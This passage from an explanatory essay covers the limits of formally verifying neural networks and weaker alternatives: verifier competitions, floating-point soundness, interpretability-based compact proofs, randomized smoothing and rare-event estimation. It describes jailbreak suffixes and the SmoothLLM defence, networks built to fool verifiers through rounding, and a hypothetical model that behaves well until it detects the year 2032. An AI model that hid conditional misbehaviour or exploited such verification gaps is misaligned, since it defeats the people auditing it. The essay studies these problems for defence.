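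Kaulen also measured the effect of widening a network. He trained image classifiers with a method that makes them easier to verify and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The specification allowed every pixel value to change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The narrower network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that it was correct and robust on 66.0%. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the share proved correct and robust fell to 60.3%.

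The wider network could still be the more robust one, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for it, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If the unsettled properties were all true, the wider network would be ahead, at 74.6% against 72.6%. A developer choosing between them based on proofs might therefore pick the less robust network because it was easier to verify.

### Two GPUs instead of one

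Memory is the other practical constraint, and adding processors only partly relieves it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading a network over two GPUs. One splits the whole calculation, including CROWN's tables of coefficients. They tested it on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, which has more than a billion weights. Peak memory per GPU fell by about half, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. They report memory use for this network but no proved property. On deeper networks, the method relies on the plain intervals that made the bounds so inaccurate in the previous section.

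The other method splits only the storage between two GPUs. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, and the two assemble each full layer just before using it, then discard the assembled copy. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. On networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 units, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%.

This saving disappeared once the verifier began to split problems into cases, because the weights then took up little of the memory. α-CROWN stores a separate slope for each unit, for each output it is bounding, and for each case it is working on. A digit-recognition network with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for slopes when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once. With the weights split between two GPUs, each GPU used 4 megabytes more than a single one had, because exchanging data took extra memory. A vision transformer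 with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte of memory.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used the second method to prove a property of the larger CIFAR-100 network from the competition. They call this the first complete verification result of its kind for a convolutional network, the standard design for images. It shows that the method works on such networks, but it did not extend what anyone could verify, because a run on a single GPU proved the same property, also without splitting it into cases, and used slightly less memory. The slopes took up more than 4 gigabytes, over 40 times as much as the weights.

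They recommend dividing the slopes among processors as the next step, which would let a verifier handle more cases at once or keep larger networks in memory. A verifier can already save memory by handling fewer cases at a time. With 512 instead of 4,096, the digit-recognition network needed only 212 megabytes. Neither method reduces the total number of cases. Doubling the number of processors at most doubles how many cases a verifier can handle in a given time, and in the worst case one more undecided unit doubles the number of cases.

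### The distance to a large language model

A common estimate puts the practical limit of verification near ten million parameters. The competition's results roughly match this estimate, but the limit varies a lot between networks. Verifiers fail on many instances for networks well below that size, such as the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers. They also succeed on some networks well above it, such as VGG-16. One benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters, but only two inputs and many zero weights, and five tools settled all of its instances in 2025.

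Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, about 7,600 times as many as VGG-16 and 105,000 times as many as the ten-million estimate. The competition's transformers that process a whole image have at most 76,000 parameters, so Mistral Large 4 is about 14 million times as large. The competition also includes larger networks with transformer layers, in a benchmark of image generators with up to 68 million parameters. But only five numbers control each generated image, so the verifier has a far smaller set of inputs to cover.

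Even these ratios understate the difference, because a language model runs once for every token it writes, and each run takes the earlier tokens as input. To prove something about a 1,000-token answer, a verifier would have to follow 1,000 runs in sequence, and any uncertainty about an early token would carry over into all the later ones.

Even if verifiers could handle a trillion parameters, their proofs would still be limited. Most specifications for the larger networks concern local robustness, so a proof for one photograph establishes nothing about any other, and little about whether the system behaves well.

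The competition does contain more ambitious specifications, but mainly for networks with few inputs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed one for a small drone, using a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. It requires that a measure of the drone's distance from its target state keeps falling, so that the drone settles down rather than spinning out of control. The networks in the cersyve benchmark have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Its specifications cover every state a controlled machine can be in. They require that the states a network labels as safe satisfy the safety constraints, and that a machine starting in one of these states never leaves the safe set. A proof of these properties is much closer to what people mean by a safety proof, and it is possible because engineers can describe the machine's state and motion in a few equations.

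The benchmark closest to a chatbot is safeNLP, which includes requests for medical advice and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Its sentences come from two datasets and have variants with the same meaning, made for example by changing a character or a word. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Each property states that a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the smallest box that contains a sentence's variants. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and refuted the other 647.

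A successful proof in safeNLP covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and takes the language model's output as given. A new paraphrase could land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples may be harmless. The creators suggest that a verified classifier could screen the inputs to a larger system. That is a realistic use for a network of this size, but it leaves the larger system unverified.

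The specification language is improving faster than the networks are growing. In 2026, the competition adopted a new version of the language that can describe how two networks relate to each other, or how one network responds to two different inputs. Proving that a network and its replacement behave alike requires statements of this kind. Two of the four new benchmarks that require this version use the ACAS Xu networks.

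### When a verifier says "proved"

In the competition, a result counts as "proved" when the tool, a large program, reports success. The tool doesn't have to produce a proof that a small checker could confirm. The organisers describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, and for now they usually discover a mistake only if another tool finds a counterexample. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan requires checkable proofs, so most of these results would not meet its standard, even for the smallest networks.

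The difference matters because tools that are sound in theory do give wrong answers. In the 2025 regular track, the organisers counted 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to break the specification exactly. When they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, which exposed more false claims of proof, and the count rose to 495. Most of the wrong answers in both counts came from SobolBox, which estimates output ranges by sampling and is not presented as sound. The other tools gave 7 under the strict rule and 58 under the looser one. In 2026, even α,β-CROWN had one answer on the list of incorrect results and missing counterexamples.

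In 2025, a benchmark called SoundnessBench had 50 instances, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so "proved" was always the wrong answer. Two tools reported "proved" a total of 30 times. The organisers counted all 30 answers as correct under the strict rule and as wrong under the looser one.

This sensitivity to a millionth comes from how computers store numbers. Most verifiers reason about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again.

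Consider a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x between 0.6 and 1. The ReLU unit is always on, and in real arithmetic the two large numbers cancel, which leaves f(x) = x. CROWN cancels them too, and correctly proves that f(x) is at least 0.6. A computer that runs the network in 32-bit arithmetic first rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts, so its output is 0 for every allowed input. The proof is valid, but the network that actually runs violates the specification.

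Ordinary training rarely produces such extreme numbers, but someone who wanted to deceive a verifier could choose them. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. The order matters because each addition rounds its result. If a computer subtracts 100,000,000 from itself and then adds 1, it gets 1, but if it adds the 1 before subtracting, it gets 0. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

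The competition's organisers ran into the same problem without any attacker. In 2025, some counterexamples broke a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software version and checked all counterexamples on an ordinary processor rather than a GPU. If a counterexample's output came within 0.0001 of breaking the specification, the tool that found it kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline results reproducible without establishing which answer is right.

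A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly at every step. The French tool PyRAT, which came third in both years, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the bounds must cover the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network, including the order in which it adds numbers. Companies often run large language models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which round far more coarsely than the 32-bit format, so a verifier would have to widen its bounds more.

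### Proofs of which computation ran

Cryptographers can prove a different kind of statement about much larger models. Suppose a company publishes a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights. When a customer sends a prompt, the company returns the answer with a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. In 2024, a system called zkLLM produced such proofs for language models with 13 billion parameters, almost 100 times as many as VGG-16.

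In the notation of the previous section, a cryptographic proof of this kind establishes that y = f(x) for one prompt x and one answer y, whereas a safety proof has to establish that ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in a set X. The cryptographic proof is feasible for large models because it covers only a single run. The prompt fixes the state of every unit, so there are no cases to split. The proof still takes many times as much computation as running the model, but that computation does not grow exponentially with the number of units.

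The cryptographic proof shows that the model wrote a given answer, not that the answer is safe, so it would hold even for instructions for making a weapon. It would still be useful alongside a safety proof. If someone had proved a property of one network, a customer could check with every answer that the company was running that network rather than a cheaper or more capable one. Systems that produce these cryptographic proofs usually replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so each prompt has exactly one correct result on any machine. A safety proof about the whole-number version would then cover exactly the calculation that ran.

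## Does knowing how a network works make proofs about it shorter?

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works from a network's weights without using a description of the algorithm they carry out. If someone has worked out that algorithm, a proof can follow it and skip most of the cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on networks small enough that they could also run every possible input for comparison. They call a proof compact if it takes far less computation than that exhaustive run.

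### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer with a single attention head, vectors of 32 numbers, and no ReLU layers. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

The researchers worked out how one network computes its answer, then checked that the other 150 work the same way. At the last position in the list, where the network gives its answer, the attention head scores all four numbers. The score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Since attention exponentiates the scores, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so attention to 50 raises the network's score for the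 answer "50". In the list 12, 50, 30, 7, almost all the weight goes to 50. Lists with close numbers are harder. In 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the weight. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the weights and computes a number b. The other is a mathematical argument that for any network with this architecture,

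(share of all lists that the network answers correctly) ≥ b.

The length of the proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs. People use their explanation of the network to design the program. If the explanation is wrong, the inequality still holds, but the lower bound b comes out low.

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by deleting the parts of the network it doesn't cover, or replacing them with average values, and checking whether the network still works. A proof requires a stricter test, which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

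The longest proof runs the network on every list and needs no explanation at all. It takes about 2^47 operations. A much shorter one relies on how attention adds things up. Take the right answer's score minus some wrong answer's score, and multiply it by the sum of exponentials in the attention formula. That sum is positive, so the sign doesn't change, and the result is a plain sum with one term per number in the list. If order is ignored, the sum for 12, 50, 30, 7 is

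T(12) + T(50) + T(30) + T(7).

Each term depends only on its own number, the largest number and the last one. The total therefore lies halfway between the totals for the lists 12, 50, 12, 7 and 30, 50, 30, 7. If the right answer wins in both of those lists, it also wins in the original. The program only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, and it allows for the worst order of each. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes 2^25 operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. Based on their formulas for operation counts, lists of ten numbers would require about 170 billion times as many operations for the exhaustive proof and about six times as many for the cubic proof.

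To get below 64^3 steps, the program has to stop considering the three numbers jointly, and for that it needs the explanation of how the network works. Attention depends mainly on the size of the attended number, so the program can treat all small enough third numbers as one group and use the worst copying behaviour found in that group. It also computes the most the direct path could favour a wrong answer, whatever the last number is, and allows for that amount in every list. These "sub-cubic" proofs take about 2^21 operations, and the best guarantees 70.2% accuracy.

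As with intervals, minimising two quantities separately gives a much looser bound when both depend on the same number. Moving the part of the second quantity that varies with that number into the first before minimising tightens the bound. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee drops to 34.9%.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
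| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with separate minimums | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what the simplification leaves out | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

Going from the exhaustive proof to the cubic one made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. The next step shortened the proof by a further factor of 16 but lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

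Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. For each one, they estimated how many free values its explanation of the network leaves for the computer to fill in, and found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer. They also found that the same proof gives a better guarantee for networks that fit the explanation more closely. They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right because most of the strategies are variations on one proof about one task.

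### Small errors that no one can explain

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle. The program simplifies the matrix that describes the direct path, then calculates an upper limit on how much the discarded remainder could matter. A careful limit gives a guarantee of 63.3%, while a cruder one covers only about 57 of 16.8 million lists, even though the networks are the same and the remainder is just as small. The careful limit works better because it depends only on differences between scores, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which answer has the highest score.

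The attention scores raise the same problem in a form that Gross and colleagues could not solve. The scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. One simple pattern, "larger columns get higher scores", is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But the network stores this table as a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out is a computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. The proof can instead simplify each matrix separately and bound the four remainders. Each remainder is small, but nobody has found a pattern in them (Gross and colleagues call them "structureless"), so the proof must allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the guarantee useless.

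A rough calculation shows where the excess comes from. Each entry in a product of four such matrices is a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms. If the terms are about the same size and their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term. A proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for all of them being the same, so its bound is 32,768 times the size of one term. This bound is about 181 times too large after one attention calculation in one layer.

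Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case limits, but these estimates would not be proofs.

### An average is not a safety guarantee

The theorem also concerns a weaker property than the ones in the verification competition. It guarantees only average accuracy over all inputs, whereas a local robustness proof holds for every input in a small region. A guarantee of 95.3% allows about 790,000 wrong answers, and a network that failed on exactly one list would still be 99.999994% accurate. Such a figure would do little to rule out a backdoor, or a chatbot that gives dangerous help once in a billion conversations.

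The method can also be used for measures other than accuracy. One could score each output 0 if it breaks a rule and 1 otherwise, and prove a lower limit on the average score. But that limit would have to be 1 or extremely close to it to exclude rare violations, and every worst-case allowance in the proof lowers it. Gross and colleagues also give every list equal weight, which is reasonable for this task. Almost all strings of 1,000 tokens are gibberish, however, so an equally weighted average over them would reveal little about how a network behaves on the prompts people write, and even less about how it behaves on those an attacker would choose.

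### Clock arithmetic and rearrangements

The four-number networks had no ReLU layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The network represents each number as angles on a circle. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but had confirmed it only by running every input. Yip and colleagues explained the step in between. The units together approximate the integral

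∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum of a and b. Each unit evaluates the curve under the integral at one value of φ, which gives one rectangle in an approximation of the area, much as in a school calculus exercise.

This explanation gives an upper bound on the layer's error that can be computed without running all the inputs, in a number of steps proportional to the layer's number of weights. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve can't stray far from the top of a narrow rectangle. For the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on which of four values of k a unit uses. The true error was 3% to 5%, so the bound was more than ten times too high.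 The main reason is that an excess in one rectangle often cancels a shortfall in the next, and they knew no way to account for that with little computation. They had explained a ReLU layer in this detail for the first time, but the problem of unexplained cancellation remained. The bound also covers only one step in the calculation and gives no guarantee about the network's answers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, got much better guarantees for some networks. The networks, which have one hidden layer, receive two rearrangements of five objects and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Other researchers had published two different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues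 proposed a third that unites them.

The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, the idealised network scores the right answer above the others by the same margin on every input, so a single run establishes the margin for all 14,400 inputs. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised margin is 10 and the differences could reduce that margin by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer.

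Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 trained networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half, even though the 100 networks averaged 100% accuracy when run on every input. They found that many of the networks for which the proof failed depart from the explanation in specific ways. For example, some lack a few of the units that the symmetry requires. A proof based on one of the older explanations guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

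A successful proof is strong evidence that an explanation is right, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed one is only weak evidence that it is wrong, because the program may have used an overly pessimistic worst-case assumption. Their results also show that a proof's success depends on a network's internal structure, not just its size. All 100 networks have the same architecture and do the same task, yet a proof that works almost perfectly for one may be useless for another.

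### Attempts on language models

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) described compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, but noted that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. Two papers from 2026 have tried to extend proofs of this general kind to language models.

People had written each compact proof by hand for one task and one type of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a procedure that could replace this work. It starts from a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model at once. The description draws on a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Once there is a recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, people no longer need to devise a new argument for each model. (AI systems that read weights might eventually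 supply the explanations too.)

The recipe limits how far the description can drift from the model's real activity, one layer at a time:

(error at this layer) ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + (new error),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. These factors multiply from layer to layer, as they do in networks trained to keep K small. The test model had 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. For this model the procedure gives a meaningful limit within a single ReLU layer, but not for the model as a whole.

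Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same unit, because the proof treats only the strongest as explained. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total effect on a unit. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60% without making the description noticeably less accurate, and to 80% with a 20% increase in the description's error. This is progress on one source of error, but the procedure still multiplies the remaining error from layer to layer.

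In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verifiers like those entered in the competition to check the explanations themselves. Researchers often study a language model through a simpler stand-in for one of its layers, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the layer's output from a few labelled features. Ladner and Althoff replaced some of the words in sentences with synonyms and built a region of vectors around the resulting activity in each layer. They then proved an upper limit on how much the stand-in can differ from the real layer anywhere in that region.

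For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the difference was substantial in every layer and grew towards the later ones. Direct searches for bad inputs also found larger differences in later layers, so a loose proof was not the only cause. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one stand-in with the proof in mind, the proved limit fell by about 90% and the stand-in used fewer features. Even so, for only two or three of its 20 strongest features could they prove that the feature stays among the strongest when synonyms replace words. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since its prediction of the next word changed after 21% of single-word replacements.

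The 90% reduction suggests that remainders can be smaller than ordinary training leaves them. But these proofs cover one layer at a time. Joining them requires the possible outputs of each block of layers to fit inside the region already checked for the next block. In Ladner and Althoff's example, the checked region was about five times too small, so they have no guarantee for the whole of GPT-2.

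*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes automated methods for finding circuits in image networks, where a circuit is a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. The methods also prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Because the proofs rely on existing verifiers, they are limited to networks small enough for those verifiers to handle.

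### Networks written from a specification

In all these studies, researchers had to work out what algorithm training had produced. When someone writes the weights deliberately, the algorithm is known from the start. In *Spec2Weights*, a preprint from November 2026, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues gave versions of Claude a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture. The model wrote a short Python program that sets every weight, without training or examples. Of 15 networks, the researchers proved 12 exactly right on every input in a stated range, in about a minute or less each. One of the 12 needed a correction first, because it gave the wrong day of the week for every date. Of the other three, one computes income tax to within $1.90, and two do tasks with noisy data that have no exact answer.

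One of the networks checks the last digit of a 16-digit card number. The rule doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9, so a 7 becomes 14 and then 5. A number is valid if all the resulting digits add up to a multiple of 10. The network has ten inputs for each of the 16 positions, one for each possible digit, followed by 192 ReLU units and two outputs. That makes

160 × 192 + 192 + 192 × 2 + 2 = 31,298

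weights and added constants. There are 10^16 card numbers, and 192 units have about 6 × 10^57 on/off patterns. Running every number is out of the question, and a verifier that tried the patterns one by one would do no better.

The proof took a tenth of a second. The program goes through the 16 positions one at a time and records every distinct set of values that could reach the ReLU units. When two partial card numbers lead to the same values, it treats them as one from then on. After the last position, only 145 distinct sets remain, which is also the number of possible totals under the rule, since 16 digits from 0 to 9 can add up to anything from 0 to 144. The network discards everything about a card number except its total. The program then checks the output for each of the 145 cases.

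The result also holds for the arithmetic of real computers, which many competition proofs don't cover. The 32-bit format represents whole numbers exactly up to 2^24, or about 16.8 million. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the sizes of all the terms entering a neuron add up to at most 2^24, measured in suitable units, the computer makes no rounding error, whatever order it adds them in. The card network stays well within this limit. The guarantee doesn't hold if the network runs in a 16-bit format.

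Another of the networks checks whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid. It has 177,878 weights, and the proof takes under a second to cover all 9^81 ways of filling the grid. The vision transformers that often defeated the best verifier in the 2025 competition are less than half that size. The comparison is not quite fair, because a Sudoku cell has nine possible values while a pixel in the competition's specifications can vary continuously. Still, the card and Sudoku proofs were short because the networks have a regular structure that the person writing the proof knew, not because of the networks' size.

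There is little reason to expect the same of language models. Every function in *Spec2Weights* already had a short, exact description before anyone built a network for it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that for a rule used on its own, "the program itself is simpler." People train networks mostly for tasks that have no such description. Training may also fail to find a simple implementation even when one exists. For checksums like the one on card numbers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that examples give gradient-based training almost no indication of which rule to learn, and their attempts to train the same architecture were consistent with this.

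## Would something weaker than a proof be enough?

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case at every step, and for most trained networks those allowances add up to a bound too loose to be useful. Researchers have therefore tried weaker requirements. Randomised smoothing takes a vote among the network's answers to noisy copies of an input, and the result provably stays the same under small changes to that input, apart from a small stated chance of error. Heuristic arguments estimate how often the network will do something bad, without any guarantee.

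### A vote among noisy copies

To classify a picture by randomised smoothing, a computer adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on the noisy copy, and repeats this thousands of times. The most common label wins. Earlier researchers had proved loose guarantees for this vote, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight one. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, get the label "cat". The vote is then "cat" for every picture within distance

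R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

The formula comes from the worst case, the arrangement of labels that lets the smallest movement of the picture change the vote. Moving the picture moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates "cat" from every other label. If a share p of the cloud is on the "cat" side, the picture is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary and has to move that far before half the cloud is on the other side.

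Nobody can compute p exactly, but sampling gives a lower limit for it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". This gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, R is 0.64. With colour values from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by 0.64 without changing the label, or all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 input picture by 0.0016 each, which is less than half a brightness step. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was certifiably correct on 49% of pictures for any change up to a distance of 0.5.

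The method works on large networks because it only runs them and doesn't use their weights. Depth, attention and undecided units therefore make no difference, and the theorem holds even for a network with an undetectable backdoor. However, a large radius requires too many runs. If all of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the radius at 99.9% confidence is 3.8σ, and doubling that would take about 500 trillion copies. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it makes the picture harder to recognise. The guarantee covers only the vote, so a company that wants its protection has to hold the vote every time it uses the network.

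### Smoothing a language model

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that randomized smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models that take in both pictures and text. It studies how the guaranteed radius shrinks with fewer samples. Its guarantee covers changes to the picture but not to the text.

Text is harder because there is no such thing as a slightly noisy word. A defence called SmoothLLM changes random characters instead. It targets jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, often by adding a strange-looking suffix to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes N altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the vote blocks the attack as

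Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where α is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack 95% of the time if α is 0.7, but only 62% of the time if α is 0.5 and 15% if it is 0.3.

To calculate α, the certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k characters of its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and uses tests of two known types of attack to inform its bounds. This is more realistic, but tests of known attacks provide little evidence about new ones.

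Even with a reliable α, the certificate would guarantee little about what a language model may write. It covers small changes to one prompt, but rephrasing a request changes most of its characters. Counting votes also requires a person or, more often, another model to sort the responses into harmful and harmless. And if the model gives a dangerous answer to an ordinary request, most of the altered copies will probably get a dangerous answer too, so dangerous answers will win the vote.

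### Independent until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI under control, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the principle behind this research, which is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. One would like to treat the structureless errors that spoiled the compact proofs as unrelated by default too.

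*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives an example about prime factors. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The problem is to estimate the average value over the numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion. Without knowing how the values are related, one can prove only that the average is between −1 and 1. If +1 and −1 are equally common and the values are unrelated, like coin tosses, the best estimate is 0, with a typical error of 1/√(2^30), or about 0.00003. Mathematicians have proved that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run. The Center notes that the presumption that the values are unrelated would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis.

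The same reasoning applies to rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, whereas measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could guarantee only that the chance is at most one in a million, because the same inputs might trigger all three conditions. If two of the conditions are then shown to always occur together, the estimate rises to 10^−12.

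Such revisions are also a weakness, because someone could point out only the connections that lower the estimate. Christiano and colleagues left open the problem of finding a general procedure that accepts valid arguments and rejects spurious ones.

### Estimating what sampling misses

If a million test prompts produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A system that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail thousands of times a day. Failures may also become more common after the tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

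In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether other methods can do better than sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or Python code. Each method had to estimate how often a particular rare token would be the model's top choice for the next token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

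Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the rare token more likely, then weight each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much. One method raises the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

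The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final vector for a sample of inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

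The table gives the average loss, where 0 is perfect. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

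Importance sampling did best at every model size, and the random-walk version of it did best on the largest model. QLD still did worse when given many more samples, so the presumption of independence itself must have caused the difference.

Wu and Hilton still think methods like QLD are worth pursuing, because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random immediately gives an estimate of 2^−256 for that output's probability.

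The ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The methods often returned zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. They repeated the test without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite at zero. This test penalized importance sampling for returning many zeros on the rarest tokens.

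Parulekar and Liu also added a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each, for example, give a combined chance of one in a billion. The new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor would probably prefer that kind of error. The new method's worst underestimates arose because it assumes a certain distribution for the model's activations, and the real distribution differs in the tails, where rare events come from.

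All these experiments concern single tokens, which a simple filter could block. The outputs people worry about, such as a long harmful plan, are much harder to define and estimate.

### Competing with sampling

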